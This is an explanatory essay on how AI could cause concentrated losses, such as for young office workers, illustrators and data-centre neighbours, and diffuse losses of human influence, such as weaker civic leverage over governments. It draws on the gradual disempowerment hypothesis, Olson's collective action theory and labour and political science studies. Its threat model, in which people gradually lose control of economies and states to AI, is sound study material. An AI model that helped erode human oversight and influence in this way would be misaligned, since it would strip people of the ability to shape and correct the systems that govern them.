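# Concentrated and Diffuse Losses of Human Influence from AI

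## What makes a loss concentrated or diffuse?

Human influence is people's capacity to shape what economies, states and cultures do by working, spending, voting, making and passing on culture, and refusing to cooperate. Artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce that capacity, and would reduce it more for some people than for others. A concentrated loss is large for each person who bears it and falls on a group small or distinct enough to identify, such as one occupation or one town. A diffuse loss spreads so widely that each person's share is small or hard to notice, even if the total is large. A voice actor who loses most of her bookings to synthetic speech bears a concentrated loss. Every citizen would bear a diffuse loss if governments needed their citizens' work and taxes less, and so had less reason to listen to them.

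People fight concentrated losses far more readily than diffuse ones, so a society's protections against AI may address the complaints of particular trades and neglect the wider loss. But trades that protect themselves could instead win rules that cover everybody. The outcome depends partly on how a loss is distributed, which involves more than the number of people affected.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

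Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any sudden takeover by machines. On their account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them in two ways. They do so explicitly when they vote, choose what to buy, boycott or strike, and implicitly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Firms need workers and workers spend their wages, so production follows what people want; Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of US gross domestic product and labour's share at around 60 per cent. Governments need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. If AI does all this work better or more cheaply, each employer, ministry and publisher has its own reason to switch to it, and people gradually lose their implicit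 influence. Their explicit influence weakens too, since a strike achieves very little when the employer can replace the strikers overnight. Losses in one area then lead to losses in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying for the freedom to replace more.

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis that Kulveit and colleagues base on incentives and historical parallels, leaving the measurement of human influence to future work. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen called theirs one of the smarter arguments he had seen but remained "very far from convinced". He expects cheap, copied models to keep ownership of AI spread out, and he found no case for thinking that AI systems would collude against people. The argument doesn't require collusion, only separate firms and governments following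 ordinary incentives. His point about ownership is stronger, because people who own a share of the machines keep an income and some say over what the economy produces, though Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push owners into delegating decisions as well. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario has society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, when conflict and organised resistance would probably change its course. The distribution of losses matters here because people who have lost a lot are the most likely to resist.

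### Five measures

Five things bear on whether a loss is concentrated, and each is a matter of degree.

| Measure | More concentrated when | More diffuse when |
|---|---|---|
| Size per person | The loss takes a large part of someone's income, work or standing | Each share is too small to change anyone's plans |
| Number of people | It falls on a group whose members one could list | It falls on most of the population |
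| Ease of tracing | Those who lose can name the decision and who took it | Many causes mix and nobody in particular decided |
| Existing organisation | Those who lose already have a union, guild or association | No body speaks for them |
| Timing | The loss arrives at a definite moment | It builds up over years |

A loss can be concentrated on some of the five factors and diffuse on others. Each clerk could lose a great deal from the automation of office work, yet the loss would fall on millions of people who have no union in common. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) named migrant farm labourers as a group with urgent shared interests and no lobby. Size and number determine how much is at stake, but whether anyone fights the loss depends at least as much on tracing, timing and organisation.

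Whether a loss is concentrated or diffuse depends partly on whether people can trace it to someone, because they can only press a demand against somebody. The political scientist Douglas Arnold applied this idea to legislators in a 1990 book on the US Congress. According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, voters who pay little attention to politics are most likely to form a view on a policy when its effects are large, early and close to home, and when someone articulate stirs them up. Politicians who want to pass a painful law therefore try to make the pain hard to trace, for instance by folding the law into a much larger bill. An illustrator whose client switches to an image generator knows who made the switch, which tool the client chose and when. By contrast, a resident whose letters to the council count for less because officials now rely on automated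 summaries of local opinion may never learn that anything changed.

Some evidence suggests that tracing matters on its own. Brian Hamel, in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, compared two job programmes from the New Deal, the American recovery effort of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid people directly, while the Public Works Administration subsidised private employment. Hamel finds that the directly paid jobs raised support for the Democratic Party, which had enacted the programmes, and that the subsidised jobs had no discernible effect on voting. These were benefits, so the result applies to losses only by analogy. Taxes are a closer case. Paul Pierson, in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), relays Harold Wilensky's argument that governments can keep taxes higher if they rely on indirect taxes, which are less visible to voters than income tax. The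 idea that tracing matters is less settled than its prominence in political science suggests. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint built on two survey experiments, notes that Arnold's claim has had little empirical attention.

Timing also affects what people notice. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over tasks one by one until none remain. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so a worker who watched only her pay would have no warning of the collapse. They also describe an economy that grows and looks prosperous to the public while people's part in its decisions shrinks. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper about government after the arrival of human-level AI, describes politicians who repeatedly turn to emergency relief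 for visibly collapsing sectors and neglect the slow loss of economic participation. By the time a slow loss is obvious, people may also have lost the jobs that let them push back by withholding their labor.

Groups that are already organised have an advantage because organising is expensive. Olson observed that the first unit of anything a group obtains together usually costs more than some of the later ones, partly because the group may have to create an organisation to get it. A trade with a union, dues and lawyers has already paid to organise for other reasons and can add AI to the agenda of its next meeting, while freelancers with the same loss per head must first find one another.

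### Why small groups with large stakes act first

More broadly, Olson argued against the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. His encyclopaedia entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008), which condenses the book, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps his money and hopes that the others pay. This is free riding, which means benefiting from a collective effort without contributing to it. The temptation to free ride grows with the size of the group. If one of two equal firms lobbies for their industry, it gets half the benefit of its spending, while a member of a group of a million gets a millionth. Clean air poses the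 same problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, because one person who pollutes less makes no difference that anyone, including her, would notice.

Some groups overcome the problem because they are small enough that each member's contribution is noticeable and members can bargain with one another. Larger groups need what Olson calls "selective incentives", which reward people who contribute or penalise those who do not. Farm organisations in the United States deducted dues from the rebates that farmers received from cooperatives. Doctors' and lawyers' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Many unions have made membership a condition of employment. The unemployed can do none of this, and they have no workplace to picket. Olson found no major country in which most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly for consumers.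 He also noted that professionals usually organise before labour unions emerge, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. If AI follows this pattern, the first protections will go to the trades best placed to organise, which may not be the ones that lose most.

In Olson's theory, a group member with far more at stake than the others may benefit enough from a shared good to provide it alone, and the rest enjoy it without contributing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and he and others found signs of it in military alliances, where larger members bear a disproportionate share of the burden. The largest member provides only as much as suits it, which is usually less than the group as a whole would want. So a union that wins a rule on AI for its own reasons may also protect people who never campaigned, if they cannot be excluded from the rule's benefits.

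### A $5 billion example

Suppose that AI costs people $5 billion a year and that a campaign could prevent it. Each person loses $25,000 if the loss falls on 200,000 workers, but $20 if it falls on 250 million adults. Taking part in the campaign takes time that a person values at $30. If she considers only her own savings, taking part is worthwhile when *p* × *v* is more than $30, where *v* is what she would save in a year if the campaign won and *p* is how much her own effort raises its chance of winning.

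For the worker, *p* must exceed 30 ÷ 25,000 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points. For the adult, it would have to exceed 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. No probability can rise by more than 1, so she would end up $10 worse off even if her effort alone guaranteed victory.

The workers may still not act. If all 200,000 contributed equally and together raised the campaign's chance of success from zero to 100%, each would have raised it by 0.0005 percentage points, which is worth 12.5 cents to her. The ordinary member therefore has reason to free ride here too. A union president or a famous performer might raise the chance by 0.12 percentage points alone, but few others could.

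Each worker's loss is large enough to be worth organising around. A union that levied $250 from each worker, 1 per cent of what each stands to lose in a year, would raise $50 million. Raising the same sum from the adults would take 20 cents each, also 1 per cent of their annual loss, but collecting each contribution would probably cost more than that. Volunteer time presents a similar problem. If every worker gave $30 worth of time, the total would be $6 million, spent to save $5 billion. If every adult did, the total would be $7.5 billion, more than the public would lose in a year.

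### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example counts a single year. If the stakes recur every year, the adult has more reason to act. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $20 a year forever is worth $400 today, so she breaks even if her effort raises the chance of winning by 7.5 percentage points. The worker's $25,000 a year is worth $500,000, which lowers the worker's threshold to 0.006 points. The ratio between them remains 1,250 to one. Discounting also misses that gains and losses of influence can build on themselves, because a public that loses leverage this year is less able to resist next year's loss. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of loop could make the process irreversible.

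Influence also has no market price. Most of the worker's $25,000 would show up on a payslip, but nobody buys or sells a slightly more attentive government, so the adult's $20 is a guess. It may be far too low for someone who will one day badly need that attention. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indirect measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and the share of widely consumed content created mostly by people. They concede that many of the systems they discuss have no outside reference point to measure against.

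People also act from duty or anger. Olson granted that some give to a cause for the feeling of moral worth, and that his theory was not much use for explaining groups that work for lost causes. For an adult who cares about everyone's loss and not only her own, spending $30 of her time makes sense if it raises the chance of saving the whole $5 billion by six in a billion. Jedlička lists reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems under threat, among the forces that could redirect the course of AI. People also ignore some burdens because they are so small, which is how Olson explained why many people who would never pay party dues still vote. He quoted Samuel Johnson, who thought that the English would vote to bring back their exiled royal family if that were enough, but would not "give twenty shillings" to do it. Similarly, an adult who would never spend $30 of time defending a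 $20 interest may still vote for it in an election she is taking part in anyway.

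## Which losses from AI fall on identifiable groups?

The $5 billion example assumed that 200,000 workers knew they were affected and what they stood to lose. Real groups of losers are harder to identify. Economists can show that fewer young people now hold the kinds of office job that AI does well, but they disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. The losses are easier to trace for illustrators, who can often name the commission they lost, and for people who live beside a data centre.

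### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could automate an occupation's tasks, and divides them into fifths.

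Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Their employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10 per cent. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have grown by the same amount. It is 19 per cent below that level, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

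Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young people, and there is no sign that they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs for any reason, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI rather than just use it for help, judging from data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of displacement across the economy.

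Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as description and don't claim that AI caused the divergence. Some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The biggest doubt is how much of it education explains. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3. But adjusting for education may hide part of AI's effect. If AI is best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, its effect should appear mainly in occupations with many graduates.

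Germany's Ifo Institute found a similar pattern, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Ifo*. Full-time employment of 20 to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 14 per cent, from about 279,000 to 239,000, even though total employment in those occupations had grown slightly since the third quarter of 2022. French evidence shows losses that are much less concentrated among the young. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports a study of job vacancies by the credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory. An extra 10 percentage points of exposure was associated with vacancy growth 12.4 per cent lower than in less exposed roles in the same sector, and the shortfall was about as large for posts requiring more than four years' experience as for posts requiring less than one.

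Canada's statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in the jobs that AI could most easily take over. Hiring of young Canadians fell in both groups, which is difficult to attribute to a technology that mostly does office work.

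### Remote work as a rival explanation

The shift to working from home could also have produced much the same pattern. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it makes junior staff less attractive to employers, because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly away from experienced colleagues. A firm hires a beginner partly for the experienced worker she will become. If training her takes longer and takes up more of a senior colleague's time, the firm will prefer someone who already knows the job.

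Lambert and Schindler assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI were largely the ones people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. When they estimated the effects separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either kind of exposure predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work held, while the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. Among similar firms and regions, those where employers had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also had fewer juniors later. The timing also supports remote work as an explanation, since the junior share of new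 hires had already fallen about 5 points from its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, according to Forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. When they added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their estimates, the 18-point gap narrowed only to 15 points. However, Brynjolfsson's team counts young people employed in each occupation up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires up to 2025. Lambert and Schindler also say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on labour markets. Remote work probably explains much of the early fall in junior hiring, but it less easily explains why the gap in the payroll data kept widening into 2026, or why it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks.

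Official unemployment figures show less damage than payroll data do. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment normally peaks. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 averaged 7.3 per cent, according to reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. This was higher than the summer before but within the normal range. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. When they added people who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed", the rate rose by nearly two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

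Both findings could be right. A graduate who cannot find work as an analyst and takes a job in a shop counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from the payroll data for analysts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find this offset in their own data, where growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss and left total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds only 1.9 per cent lower. So far these people have mostly lost careers and prospects, which matters a good deal for their later influence but does not show up as high graduate unemployment.

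### The applicant who is never hired

Irene Chang graduated from Georgia Tech in May 2026 with a degree in engineering. By August she had sent about 450 applications and had about 19 interviews but no offers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Jacqueline Kline, who has a master's degree in communications, had applied for more than 500 jobs. Both suspect AI is part of the reason, and 47 per cent of recent graduates in a survey by the recruitment site ZipRecruiter said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

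Neither woman can check whether an employer gave the work to AI, preferred someone experienced because the team works from home, or cut the post to save money. The employer may also never have advertised the post. Aurélien Duthoit, an economist at Coface, points out that firms can adjust "quietly" by putting off a recruitment or not replacing someone who leaves. Economists with hundreds of millions of records disagree about the cause, so an applicant with only her rejection emails has little chance of establishing it.

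This loss is large for each person, and statisticians can define the affected group precisely by age and occupation, but its members are very hard to organise. Workers who are laid off together have an employer to confront, a layoff date, colleagues who know one another and sometimes a union. Applicants have none of these, and the people best placed to join them are strangers competing for the same jobs. Unions mostly recruit people who already have jobs, and most people already in exposed occupations are keeping theirs, so a union can serve its members well while their employer stops hiring. Germany has 40,000 fewer young full-time workers in the most exposed occupations than it had before, and nobody could list the 40,000 people who would otherwise have held those jobs.

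The group also loses its members quickly. Anyone who finds work, even work she didn't want, has less reason to campaign about the job she didn't get. Others never enter the threatened trade. Hindustan Times' *Youngsters are AI-proofing their future careers* gives two historical examples. Hillary Vipond of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that young men in Victorian Britain almost entirely stopped entering the old craft of bootmaking when machines began to threaten it. In the United States, the number of young people who became drivers of horse-drawn carts fell by a third in the 1910s, well before the occupation collapsed in the 1920s. Avoiding a threatened trade makes sense for each person, but it deprives the trade of the people who would have had the longest stake in defending it.

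Surveys that ask about lost jobs miss people who have never had a job in their field, because they had none to lose. In the summer of 2026, YouGov asked 1,250 American workers, on behalf of the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that about 3 per cent said yes, and about 9 per cent said AI had helped them get a promotion. The research is unfinished and has not been peer reviewed.

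Another survey covered 1,000 US workers who had lost a job within the past five years. Computing workers, city residents and people who know AI well were more likely to blame AI for the loss. Workers who blamed AI were also more likely to have found new work, and found it faster, than those who lost their jobs for other reasons. These answers don't prove that AI was responsible, since people who know the technology may simply think of it first. But if the pattern is real, the workers who can identify AI as the cause of their job loss have the least need to fight it.

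People also cannot easily organise in advance, because it is unclear who will lose. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint in political science, finds that current models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable. Scores that rate occupations' exposure to AI are an imperfect guide even to current use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers in which such scores explained only about half of the variation in how much people used AI. The scores predicted that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 per cent did, because privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes made them cautious.

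### Better-paid losers

Unlike most groups harmed by automation, the workers most exposed to AI are well off on average. Lichtenberg reports a September 2026 Morgan Stanley analysis in which nearly 70 per cent of workers in highly exposed occupations held a bachelor's degree, compared with about 10 per cent in occupations with low exposure. Median pay was $97,000 in the first group and $46,000 in the second. Many of the highly exposed workers also own shares, so they gain as technology companies rise in value while their jobs become less secure.

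Their money and education should help them politically, because they can pay for lawyers and lobbyists and tend to know how to reach a legislator. But they may get less sympathy, because someone on $46,000 a year could reasonably ask why her taxes or higher prices should protect someone who earns twice as much. There isn't much sign of such resentment yet. Lichtenberg cites the campaign group Public Citizen's finding that nearly three-quarters of Americans want the government to act on job losses from AI. But wanting the government to act doesn't show that people would pay for a scheme whose main beneficiaries were accountants and software developers.

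Averages also don't show which exposed workers are losing. In Morgan Stanley's figures, the top fifth of earners hold 87 per cent of directly owned shares and mutual funds, and households headed by people over 55 hold 79 per cent. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job as an analyst has little of the profession's wealth, despite sharing its reputation for privilege.

Low-paid workers in exposed jobs may be losing wage growth. Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo matched data on how people use Claude with official wages for 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. In the 11 occupations they classed as highly exposed, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 than in occupations with low exposure, and employment did not change significantly. The slowdown was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and negligible for the highest-paid. Edlich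 and Slok estimate the total loss at about $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each.

This conflicts with the payroll study, in which employment fell for the young and base pay hardly changed. Edlich and Slok rely on very few exposed occupations, and pooling all ages could hide a fall among the youngest, so their estimate is the less robust of the two. If it is right, this is another loss that people would struggle to notice, because a missing raise looks much like an ordinary bad year. Few of those affected have a union to compare their pay with other trades', since under 7 per cent of American private-sector workers are in unions, according to Lichtenberg.

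### Creative trades

Freelance artists deal directly with their clients, so they can often trace a loss to its cause better than office workers can, and their professional associations have surveyed them about it. Znews' Vietnamese report *Ngày càng nhiều họa sĩ minh họa mất việc vì AI* gives detailed results from the UK's Association of Illustrators. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers British photographers, and The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* covers a much larger survey by the Freelance League of Japan.

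| Group | Replies | Share who report losses to AI | What happened to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK illustrators | 549 | 46% lost work (32% the year before) | More than half earned less over 12 months; 22% saw their income from illustration more than halve, from all causes |
| UK photographers | About 600 | 58% lost work | Average income rose 10% over the year |
| Japanese creative workers | 24,991 | About 12% lost income | 9.3% lost between a tenth and a half; 2.7% lost more than half |

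The illustrators' survey gives the best idea of what lost commissions cost. Among respondents who blamed AI for lost work and could estimate the loss, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in a year, and nearly a quarter had lost at least £10,000. AI has also harmed some of the work that remains. Thirty-one per cent had faced pressure to lower their fees, and 36 per cent had been asked to copy, refine or redraw AI-generated images.

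All of these figures depend on who chose to reply. Only about a fifth of the photographers' association answered, and members who had lost work had more reason to do so. The 2025 survey of illustrators had about 5,000 participants, nearly ten times as many as the 2026 one, so some of the rise from 32 to 46 per cent could come from a change in who took part. The photographers' rising income is hard to reconcile with the loss of so much work, unless they replaced it with other work or raised their prices. The photographers who did worst may also have already left the trade.

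PetaPixel gives the photographers' total loss as £1,012 million, or £34,900 each, but converts the total to $1.4 million. The dollar figure suggests that the total was really £1.012 million, which at £34,900 each would cover only 29 people. That would still be a serious loss for each of them, but far less than a billion-pound loss to the profession.

Fear of losing income is also much more common than reported loss. In Japan 88.6 per cent of respondents regarded generative AI as a threat to their livelihood, about seven times as many as said that it had already reduced their income. Their fears may prove accurate, since clients were already demanding shorter deadlines and lower fees, but a forecast of lost income is a different kind of evidence from a cancelled contract. Similar caution applies to the joint report that British photographers, illustrators, authors, musicians and actors published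 through their professional bodies in January 2026, which called generative AI "the greatest act of theft in modern history", because it is a statement of grievance by groups that were lobbying Parliament at the time. The two British surveys cover only people who make images, so their results may not apply to translators, voice actors or musicians, who work under different contracts and face different software.

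### Places

Jobs exposed to AI cluster in cities. Lichtenberg cites Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, who found that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI were mainly urban areas that leaned left in the 2024 election. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University calls these areas the "Wired Belt", after the Rust Belt of former industrial towns. The comparison may mislead about how a decline would feel. When a steelworks closes, a town loses its main employer in a day. If a thousand offices each hire two fewer trainees, a city can lose as many jobs with no closure to protest against.

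Data centres impose concentrated losses on their neighbours, who bear the noise, the loss of land and any strain on local water, which the centres often use for cooling. Data centres also draw large amounts of electricity, and the cost of supplying it can be more diffuse, because a utility that builds new power lines or generating plants to serve a data centre may recover part of the cost from all of its customers.

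The evidence on public opinion is much firmer than the evidence on electricity bills. In polls by Politico, the share of Americans who believed that data centres raise electricity bills grew from 43 per cent in January 2026 to nearly 60 per cent in July, and about 60 per cent said that the projects cost more than they give back. Gallup found in May that seven in ten opposed a data centre in their own area. These polls don't measure how much a data centre adds to a household's bill, which also depends on fuel prices and the cost of grid repairs. Lichtenberg treats the polls as a sign that the public noticed the burden before economists did. That could be true, but people can also be wrong about why their bills went up.

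Residents can act without settling that question. A proposed data centre has an owner and an address, and in many places it needs a permit that local officials can refuse. Because the project needs the site, the people around it have leverage over the developer, as workers do when they can strike. According to the monitoring group Data Center Watch, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, as many projects as in all of 2025.

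## Which losses of human influence are spread across everyone?

Almost everyone would lose some influence, mostly too little to notice, if their government came to need its citizens a little less, if legislators gave slightly less weight to poorer voters, or if machines made a growing share of the music everyone hears. People would have no clear target for protest against these losses, whereas opponents of a data centre know who the developer is and where to protest. The evidence for these losses is thinner than the evidence on jobs, and much of it comes from places and periods in which AI played no part.

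### Taxes, work and obedience

Citizens have some influence over their governments because governments need things from them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive because they relied on their populations for taxes, labour and military service. A state that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated mass army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and every government relies on most people paying their taxes and obeying the law voluntarily.

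AI could weaken this hold through tax revenue. If AI systems take over more of the work, wages would shrink as a share of the economy while the profits of companies that use AI grow. The government would then get more of its revenue from those profits. It would lose less when its people are badly educated, unwell or uncooperative, so it would have less reason to spend on schools or make concessions to voters.

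Suppose a government raises $100, of which $80 comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. If a tenth of the population stops working and paying in protest, the government loses $8, or 8 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose that AI doubles total revenue to $200 and the part from ordinary people falls to $20. The same protest costs the government $2, or 1 per cent. The government is also richer and may well provide better services, so few citizens would have a reason to complain while the change was happening.

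The police and army are a separate source of leverage. A government cannot antagonise its soldiers and police officers too much, or badly harm the communities they come from, because they might refuse orders, overthrow it, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons would let a government control more people with fewer officers, and might let it stop a protest before it grew. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar loss of human influence in the law. Officials and judges now use discretion when they apply a rule. If AI systems came to draft and interpret legislation, the law could become so complex that people needed AI to understand their own rights.

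No state has yet relied on AI profits for its income, so Kulveit and colleagues look at "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil or other outside revenue. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani set out the idea in 1987. When a government barely taxes its people, they take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Many studies support this theory, finding that authoritarian countries with more oil wealth are less likely to become democracies, according to Andersen and Ross, who study the politics of oil. But countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, which could explain the pattern. Causation could also run the other way, since a government too weak to collect taxes may pump more oil to make up for it. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared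 each country with itself over time. They found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy or with less complete transitions to it. Their later work, using data for 1800 to 2006, again found no such systematic tendency.

Comparing a country with its own past is a fairer test than comparing Saudi Arabia with Sweden, but a very long record has a weakness. Foreign companies kept much of the oil income until producing countries took control of their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s, so for most of the period oil did little to free rulers from their taxpayers. The dispute is also mostly about whether oil keeps dictatorships in place, while a citizen of a democracy wants to know whether new revenue could weaken an existing democracy. Norway, a settled democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, is an encouraging example.

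AI could have a larger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to teach, fight and run its offices, and AI might do much of that work. But private companies own most AI systems, whereas states usually control their oil, so some of the leverage that citizens lost would pass to those companies instead of the government. The oil comparison makes the tax mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be or when it would start. Total employment in the American payroll data is still growing, so the effect has probably been negligible so far.

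### Whose views legislators follow

Policy responsiveness, or how closely government decisions follow what citizens want, is easier to study because surveys record what people want and legislatures record what they decide. The best-known American result comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 article by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Its central finding was that economic elites and interest groups can shape US policy, while less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" over it, as Gilens and Page put it in a later reply to their critics excerpted on Election Law Blog.

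Peter Enns, Omar Bashir and Robert Erikson have all published articles that question this line of research. One difficulty is that rich and poor people often want the same thing. When they do, a government that listened only to the rich would make the same decisions as one that listened to everybody, so researchers can tell whose views count only when the two groups disagree. Another difficulty is that a national survey contains few poor respondents from any one place, so researchers can measure their opinions imprecisely, which makes the government seem less responsive to them than it is.

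If Gilens and Page are broadly right, many people now get what they want from government because affluent people happen to want it too. That would be a fragile basis for influence, and AI could undermine it by making the two groups' interests diverge. People who live on dividends from automated companies might disagree with people who live on wages about many things they agree on today.

Their finding also complicates the theory of civic leverage. The US government already depends on the work and taxes of people whose views it seems to ignore, so being needed is not enough to give people influence. Someone has to turn that dependence into pressure, and unions are an obvious candidate. *Curbing Unequal Representation* (Becher and Stegmueller, 2019) tests whether unions do this in the US House of Representatives.

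Becher and Stegmueller used 27 votes held between 2005 and 2012, including votes on the minimum wage, health insurance and a trade agreement with Central America. A large survey had asked people how they would have voted on each, and the analysis included 223,000 of its respondents. They used census records to adjust the answers to match the population of each congressional district, then estimated support for each bill among the poorest third and the richest third of its residents. The two groups' support differed by 17 percentage points on average. They measured union strength by adding up the membership that almost 30,000 local unions had reported to the Department of Labor, where filing false figures is a crime.

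In simplified form, their model of how a representative votes is:

probability of voting yes = (*a* + *b* × *U*) × support among the poor + (*c* + *d* × *U*) × support among the rich + a constant for the district

*U* is union membership in the district, on a logarithmic scale. Support and membership are in standard deviations, a measure of how much they typically vary. Without unions in the model, *c* was 13.6, so a representative was 13.6 percentage points more likely to vote yes when support among the rich was one standard deviation higher. For the poor, *a* was only 1.6, and its margin of error included zero.

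The coefficients *b* and *d* show how union membership changes this. Becher and Stegmueller estimated them in several ways.

| Method | Change in responsiveness to the poor (*b*) | Change in responsiveness to the rich (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| District constants only | +10.6 points | −6.3 points |
| Adding controls for union law, community life and the make-up of each district | +4.5 | −2.8 |
| Using only the variation that comes from mining and steel in 1950 | +7.6 | −5.2 |

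The last method addresses the possibility that places that care about their poorer residents both join unions and elect sympathetic representatives. The two could then go together even if unions had no effect. In the early 1950s, mines and steel plants had unions throughout the country, even in the South, where unions were otherwise weak. The location of coal and ore determined where most of these workplaces were, and unions later spread from them to nearby industries. Part of the difference in union membership between districts today therefore comes from geology, and Becher and Stegmueller used only that part to estimate the effect of unions.

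Adding the last row of the table to the earlier figures gives a rough estimate of the effect. In a district with union membership one standard deviation above average, responsiveness to the poor would rise from 1.6 to about 9 points, and responsiveness to the rich would fall from 13.6 to about 8. In the published version, *Reducing Unequal Representation* (2020), Becher and Stegmueller conclude that legislators in districts with relatively strong unions are about equally responsive to rich and poor.

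Unions seem to achieve this partly with money and partly by affecting who wins elections. Union membership one standard deviation higher was associated with about $178,500 more in campaign contributions from labour and a higher chance that the district elected a Democrat. Unions' effect was also larger on votes where the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had taken a position beforehand. Becher and Stegmueller suggest that the threat of a union campaign alone can change a representative's vote, and that local unions help representatives learn what poorer constituents think.

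Their method may credit unions with the influence of other organisations that speak for poor people, if mining unions left such organisations behind. Gilens and Page concluded that unions and other mass membership groups have little or no independent influence on national policy. Both findings could be true, because a House member's vote doesn't become policy unless the Senate and the president also agree.

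Most of the poorer residents in these districts do not belong to a union, so if a union closes, the loss is both concentrated and diffuse. Suppose that AI allows a company to shut a call centre with 3,000 union members. The members lose their jobs and their contract, and they know when it happened and who decided it. The poorest third of a House district is more than 230,000 of its roughly 700,000 people. Their representative becomes slightly less likely to vote as they would like, but nothing alerts them to the change, since no single vote would reveal it.

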